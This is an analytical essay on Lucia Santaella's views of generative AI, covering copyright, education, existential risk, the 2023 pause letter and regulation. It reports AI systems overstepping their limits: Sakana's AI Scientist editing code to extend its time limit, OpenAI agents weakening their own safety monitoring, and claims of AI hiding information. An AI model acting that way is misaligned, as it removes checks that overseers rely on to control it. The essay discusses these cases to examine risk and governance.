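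The complaint concerns training as well as resemblance. Souza, Pires and Palma (2025), in *Reflexões sobre a IAG sob a perspectiva de Lucia Santaella*, stress that companies trained their systems on articles and books without the authors' consent. This copying happens before the system produces anything, so comparing its output with the originals cannot settle whether the copying was lawful. In 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had made fair use of books in training, but that keeping pirated copies was not fair use. The company then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion.

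In November 2023, the Brazilian Book Chamber, which organises the Jabuti prize, disqualified an edition of *Frankenstein* that Vicente Pessôa had illustrated with the image generator Midjourney. The Chamber explained that its rules did not provide for works made with AI. Santaella said in the interview that the organisers had awarded the prize and then taken it back, but the book was still in the running for best illustration when it was disqualified.

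The correct version supports Santaella's argument for writing rules in advance, because Pessôa could not have broken a rule that did not exist. It gives less support to the claim that prohibition is foolish. An illustration prize may exist to reward drawing, and its organisers can exclude image generators for the same reason that a footrace excludes bicycles. Santaella noted that competitions for work made with AI had already begun to appear, and such artists could enter those instead.

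### Schools and universities

Santaella's case against bans is stronger in education, where she argues that students will use AI anyway. The TECCOGS manual said in early 2024 that prohibition must be "among the worst paths", since it encourages students to use ChatGPT secretly and no tool could detect this reliably. It would be no better for teachers to ignore the matter. The manual includes a guide for students, teachers and administrators because Santaella saw that Brazilian educators had almost no clear instructions. The worry was that ChatGPT is always ready to help and also to "do it for us".

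Santaella's August 2023 book, *Há como deter a invasão do ChatGPT?*, gives the longer argument. According to Ferraro and Coelho (2024), in *Há como deter o ChatGPT?*, the book's chapter on education describes how universities first responded with bans because they feared plagiarism and the end of critical thinking. Santaella replies that AI is already part of students' lives and will be part of their work, so schools should use it in the classroom and for administrative tasks. They reject "pedagogical inertia" and want a broad change in the teacher's role, because information that used to belong to the classroom is now everywhere, "first online, then in chatbots". Santaella calls this a new beginning for education.

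Students could look things up long before 2022. The main change is that a chatbot can also write the essay that was supposed to make them think. Souza and colleagues argue that people develop their thinking by structuring arguments in writing. In Santaella's example of the alphabet, memories weakened but the community gained a library. Schools set essays to train the students who write them, so when a chatbot writes one on the causes of the First World War, the student loses that training and no collective gain makes up for it. This does not justify a ban, but it does mean that teachers must decide which work students should do unaided and find ways to check that they did.

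Santaella returned to the teacher's role in a lecture at the University of Sorocaba on 29 May 2025. According to Souza and colleagues, Santaella said that critical thinking has to adapt as humans evolve, and that society cannot blame AI for everything it fails to understand, because AI reflects contradictions people already had. Santaella saw dependence on technology as part of being human and suggested that the trouble may be that machines advance faster than people can adapt. Santaella contrasted educators with influencers, who appeal to each follower's illusion of being a separate ego, and said educators should take collective responsibility for where AI is heading and influence students for the better. This is a worthy purpose, but it leaves open what teachers should do differently in the classroom.

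The 2023 book raises the question of how countries like Brazil can respond when teachers are overworked and many schools lack basic connectivity, but Ferraro and Coelho find no answer in it. They recommend the book warmly, but object that using AI in Brazilian education requires excellent initial and continuing training for teachers, and heavy investment in infrastructure so that every student can connect. Without these, telling teachers to overcome their inertia amounts to giving them another task.

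Santaella had already agreed with part of this objection in an interview with Baptista and Fusaro (2017), in *Signos Tecnológicos Educacionais*. Santaella said that Brazilian education had failed at every level, including postgraduate study, and that poor infrastructure was one of very many causes. They argued that education depends first on well-prepared teachers whose work society respects, and pointed to Germany, where teachers study for about five years, complete a two-year probation and then earn a decent salary. They also blamed centralised control and ministers who dismantled what their predecessors had built. Even so, they predicted that up-to-date education would very soon be impossible without AI.

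Pesce, Hessel and Bruno, in *Generative and degenerative artificial intelligence*, cite Santaella among those who think generative AI could adapt learning to different styles and paces. Trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 tested a similar idea, with mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khan Academy's exercises with an AI tutor brought small gains, similar to those from the exercises alone, and that students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course at an American university and found that access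 to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

The trials differ too much in students, subjects and tools to establish why some worked better than others. The best result came where teachers led the sessions, which fits Santaella's emphasis on teachers, and in a country much poorer than Brazil. But the stronger students in Sierra Leone gained the most, so a tutor that raised average scores in Brazil could also widen the gap between stronger and weaker pupils, even if every school had a good internet connection.

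## How does Santaella weigh catastrophic risk, and how should AI be governed?

Santaella listed existential risks among AI's dangers in 2024 and again in 2025, but gave no scenario or probability either time. In AI debates, the term usually refers to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, unlike harms to privacy, work and schooling, which a society can notice and try to repair. But Santaella may not have used it to mean extinction.

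### What Santaella means by "existential"

In 2024 Santaella told Ormaneze that regulation was urgent because AI can now cause many kinds of risk, "including existential ones", in social, political, cultural and personal life. By "existential" she seems to mean damage to how people live and understand themselves, as in "existential crisis", rather than extinction. Extinction would be an odd risk to place in cultural or personal life, and few people thought the chatbots of 2024 could cause it.

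The 2025 article on ethics is harder to interpret. Santaella names "risks, including existential ones" among the recurring themes in writing about AI, where the phrase often means extinction, but the article does not pursue the subject. It cites a chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on catastrophic risk from AI, on rights and the moral status of machines, but leaves out the chapter's closing discussion of machines far more intelligent than people. It also quotes, without comment, a review of an anthology that has a section on the risks of "superintelligence".

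In the essay on o1, Santaella called AI's dilemmas "worrying and even frightening" and their consequences unpredictable. The examples were energy use, resource extraction, the power of technology companies, lost jobs and deepfakes. Santaella came closest to a verdict on humanity's future at the end of the 2024 interview. Astonished by how well GPT-4o imitated people, they wondered how humans would fare in the competition, but said they had no apocalyptic tendencies and were hoping for a good result.

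Santaella seems to worry mainly about damage to society and to leave extinction to others. That is reasonable for a semiotician, but it affects their advice on pausing research. Santaella treats technology as a prosthesis and weighs its losses against its gains, as with the alphabet, but extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the gains. Anyone who thinks extinction even slightly likely has a reason to stop research early that does not apply to deepfakes. Santaella opposes a pause but sets this possibility aside without arguing that it is negligible.

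### Guilt, theatre and the 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme technological risks, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. When Ormaneze asked about scientists who wanted to slow research down, Santaella replied that such appeals came from the unconscious guilt of developers who had already "lined their pockets". If the guilt was not unconscious, she said, the appeals were "pure theatre". She granted that they could serve as warnings but said they offered no solutions.

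The charge of theatre fits some people. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company within months. In an interview with Teixeira (2025), Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who once directed machine learning at Amazon, makes the harsher accusation that big technology companies play up the existential threat only to protect their markets. But many signatories were academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, Bengio was still warning three years later, saying in May 2026 that there was already evidence of AI systems acting against human instructions and hiding information.

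Even a guilty or cynical person can give a correct warning. Santaella has particular reason to accept this, because they argue that AI reasons, and that argument depends on separating an inference from the feelings of whoever makes it.

They are also wrong that the appeals offered no solutions, at least for the best-known one. Santana and Pieroni (2023), in *A Inteligência Artificial representada em Genshin Impact, iniciativas regulatórias e letramento algorítmico*, list what its signatories wanted from governments: regulators dedicated to AI, a system of audits and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and resources to cope with economic and political disruption. The signatories added that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. Santaella wants much the same measures, apart from the six-month pause, but describes them in less detail.

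### Peirce's rule

Santaella's main argument against a pause comes from Peirce, who wrote "Do not block the way of inquiry." Santaella concludes that slowing research is the wrong course and that regulation should balance its development.

Peirce gave the rule in a lecture of 1898. He derived it from the principle that people who want to learn must not be satisfied with what they already think. He then described four ways of blocking inquiry:

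- asserting something with absolute certainty;
- claiming that nobody can ever know a particular thing;
- declaring some element of science basic and beyond explanation;
- believing that a law has reached its final and perfect form.

All four are forms of dogmatism, and none concerns the safety of an experiment. In the first lecture of the same series, Peirce distinguished science, where people may try any hypothesis, from matters of vital importance, where he trusted instinct and custom more than fresh reasoning. Training and selling a powerful AI system is partly science, but it is also a practical act that affects people who never agreed to take part.

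The proposed pause would also have allowed most inquiry to continue, since it covered only the largest systems and its supporters wanted laboratories to spend the time on safety work. Commercial secrecy blocks inquiry more directly, because outside researchers cannot properly study a model when its maker keeps the data and methods private. Santaella remarks that Peirce lived in the early days of capitalism, not under today's "unbridled" neoliberalism, but does not ask how this changes his rule. A law that gave independent researchers access to the models would follow that rule better than letting companies train them in secret.

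Santaella's position has a better defence than the one they give. Researchers learn how powerful systems fail partly by studying them, so a ban on building them may delay the knowledge that would make them safe. A fixed-length pause ends whether or not anyone has learned enough, and frightened people can always ask to extend it. It also depends on the companies' cooperation, and the laboratories did not stop in 2023. A law can instead allow a company to continue once its system has passed certain tests, and courts can enforce it. This is a good argument for conditional rules over a voluntary pause. But a company that fails the tests would have to stop until it passes, so such regulation includes the power to halt research.

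### The lesson of biotechnology

Santaella's usual example of successful regulation is genetic engineering. Referring to that field and to biotechnology in general, Santaella asked Ormaneze, "What would they be capable of without a regulatory ethics?" But genetic engineering had its own moratorium. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, they met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US government issued its own guidelines the following year.

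The pause gave scientists time to work out the kind of regulation Santaella admires. The Future of Life Institute knew this history. Santana and Pieroni point out that it held a 2017 conference on AI principles at the same place, and that the 2023 letter drew on those principles.

Biotechnology law also forbids some research altogether. Brazil's 2005 biosafety law bans human cloning and the genetic engineering of human embryos. Santaella's praise of regulation suggests that they accept such bans. If so, Peirce's rule has exceptions, and Santaella would need to explain why no AI research could be an exception.

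The history also supports Santaella's position in another respect. The geneticists of 1974 were a small community that lived largely on public grants and had almost nothing to sell. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and any company that stops alone may lose both. A voluntary pause is therefore much less likely to work for AI, which is a good reason to prefer law and an equally good reason to doubt that companies will restrain themselves because their staff have studied ethics.

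### The program that wanted more time

The essay on o1 also discusses a case that Santaella found more disturbing than OpenAI's new model. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI, working with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia, presented the "AI Scientist". This program uses language models to carry out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper, including writing and running the code for its experiments. During testing, it tried to change its code to extend a time limit on its work instead of making the code run faster.

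Drawing on a report by the journalist Benj Edwards in *Ars Technica*, Santaella compared a program that rewrites its code to prolong its existence to the androids in *Blade Runner*, who attack their maker because he gave them short lives. Santaella thought others had missed this analogy, which rests on the idea that intelligence, and above all life, wants to endure. Santaella ended by hoping that AI would remain "under the prudent tutelage of the human".

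The analogy does not fit the case, because the limit applied to an experiment and the program would have gone on existing whether or not the experiment finished. The program had a task, a limit that got in the way and permission to edit the code that set the limit, which is enough to explain what it did. Santaella has herself warned against this kind of comparison. *Confusões e dilemas da antropomorfização das inteligências artificiais* (Röhe and Santaella, 2023) traces much of the confusion about generative AI to people who imagine it as human-like, as if it could feel.

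Santaella made the analogy harder still to defend in a talk on 13 November 2025, where she described *conatus*, the philosopher Baruch Spinoza's term for the effort to go on existing, as the essence of the human being. The talk is printed in IEA's *O Jornalismo entre a Sobrevivência e a Relevância* (2025), the proceedings of a seminar at USP. Spinoza himself attributed *conatus* to every thing, so it would apply to a stone as well as to the AI Scientist.

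AI safety researchers can explain the Sakana case without assuming that the system wanted to live. Almost every task is easier to finish when a system has more time, more access and nobody about to switch it off, so a system that is good at finishing tasks may remove limits simply because they are in the way. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and on this view the Sakana case is a small and harmless example of a serious problem. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

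Human tutelage is thus a sensible demand even if the analogy is wrong, but it is hard to carry out. Santaella notes that checking an AI agent's work can take as long as producing it, and longer for people who did not develop the system. Supervisors who read everything would lose most of the time the machine had saved them. Another method is to restrict what the system can reach. Edwards recommended this, writing that AI should not run autonomously in a system that "isn't isolated from the world". Santaella's paraphrase reverses the advice, warning against letting AI run autonomously in isolation from the world.

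### Who answers for what AI does?

Santaella notes in the same essay that people choose and build the networks, train the algorithms and set the targets. Santaella concludes that, "for now", all responsibility for AI and its consequences belongs to human beings. Investors and developers owe society an account of what they do, and the public has to demand it.

This is hard to reconcile with Katherine Hayles's warning about an ethics of free individuals, which Santaella quotes approvingly in the 2025 article. Buzato (2023) explains in *Inteligência artificial, pós-humanismo e Educação* that, in Hayles's model, even technical processes without consciousness can have moral and political agency. If machines share in the agency, Santaella needs to explain why they do not share the responsibility.

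One answer is that causing harm is different from being accountable for it. Suppose a hospital's software ranks emergency patients, a nurse follows the ranking, and a patient near the bottom dies. The software helped to cause the death, but it cannot face the family, pay compensation or lose a licence. Only people and institutions can do those things, so they remain accountable however much machines decide. But "human beings" is too vague to establish who is liable. The developer can blame the hospital, the hospital can blame the nurse, and the nurse can say that the ranking looked reliable. Liability rules, which the signatories of the 2023 letter requested, would establish in advance who is liable.

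Santaella does not say what would end "for now". Leaving this open is risky, because a company facing a lawsuit would have an incentive to argue that its system had become autonomous enough to be held responsible.

Luciano Floridi's separation of agency from intelligence closes this loophole more easily. If AI acts without understanding anything, greater power to act does not make it answerable, and its makers and users remain responsible. The separation also fits the Sakana case, where the program did something unexpected but need not have wanted anything. Santaella, who calls the separation mistaken and argues that AI thinks and reasons, must explain why a reasoning system bears no responsibility for what it does. Santaella's best answer would probably be that AI has nothing at stake because it has no body and no life among other people.

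Santaella and Floridi agree more in practice than in theory. In the 2025 talk on situated AI, Santaella endorsed Floridi's description of the author of an AI-generated work as an architect, responsible for the demands and restrictions placed on the system. Floridi also opposes trying to slow AI down, as he told Fontevecchia. But he is much more dismissive of catastrophic risk. Garcia (2026), in *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação*, presents Floridi's view that the theory of an AI apocalypse combines disinformation, propaganda, vested interests and greed. Santaella allows that such alarms can be useful warnings. Floridi's own theory does not show that the alarms are false, since a system that acts without understanding could do great damage by accident.

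### Binding rules

Santaella holds that the ethics of AI cannot be separated from regulation, which is a legal matter rooted in the protection of fundamental rights. In the 2025 article, Santaella defends regulation "vehemently" but admits "I am not a specialist in the subject". This admission follows what Santaella calls the ethics of the place from which one speaks, the principle that people should speak only about what they know. In the situated AI talk, they named education, creativity and ethics as their own areas. This modesty is refreshing in a field where many people are quick to claim expertise, and it helps explain why Santaella proposes no tests, thresholds or penalties. But they could have shown the same modesty when judging the motives of people who want a pause.

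Santaella described the rules of several countries in nearly identical words in 2024 and 2025, and the description needs correcting and updating:

- Santaella presented the European Union's AI Act as setting strict standards of data protection and sorting AI by risk. The sorting is the heart of the Act, while data protection rests mainly on an older law, the GDPR. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). But the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
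- Santaella wrote that the United States had implemented the principles of the "AI Blueprint". This was a White House document of 2022 without legal force. In November 2026 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).
- In Brazil, Santaella said, a temporary commission was leading the debate. By the time the 2025 article appeared, the Senate had passed Bill 2338, in December 2024, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The 2023 draft, which Santana and Pieroni describe, covered systems of "excessive" and "high" risk.

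These changes weaken Santaella's suggestion that the world is moving steadily towards regulation. Within a few months, the EU has both gained powers and delayed duties, and the US government rejects strong rules. Wolf (2026), in *Por que o mundo precisa regulamentar a IA*, agrees with Santaella that governments should try to regulate AI, but expects them to fail.

### Situated ethics and the education of developers

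Santaella does not think law is enough. They told Ormaneze that regulation should uphold universal human values, and that beneath these there should be a "situated ethics" that accounts for geopolitical contradictions. The 2025 article gives the example of AI operating on a hyperconnected planet where whole populations still live in inhuman conditions. In the situated AI talk, "situated ethics" also covers the norms of each field.

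Attention to local conditions makes sense because a country that mainly buys AI may need different protections from one that builds it. Giving universal values priority also matters, because otherwise a government could excuse mass surveillance as a local custom. Santaella does not say how to settle conflicts between the two.

They want situated ethics to lead to ethics education at every level, including outside formal schooling, and especially in data engineering and other courses that train developers. Santana and Pieroni object that Brazil's 2023 bill gave too little weight to digital literacy and mentioned only "awareness" of AI systems. It makes sense to start with developers, because an engineer trained in ethics may notice that a set of medical records leaves out poor patients before anyone builds a product on it.

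But engineers seldom decide when a product goes on sale. In the November 2025 talk, Santaella said that people had never talked so much about ethics and had probably never lacked it so badly, and she recalled Peirce's prediction of an age of greed. If greed is the problem, teaching engineers to recognise a danger will not be enough. The law would also have to protect engineers who refuse to go along with it and punish employers who ignore them.

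Situated ethics is also better suited to everyday harms than to catastrophe. Brazil can decide how its banks, schools and hospitals use AI, but it cannot inspect a training run in California, and a disaster that began there might affect Brazil too. Wolf's article suggests a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China. Such a pact would probably have to limit some research, and Santaella's reading of Peirce rules out such limits.
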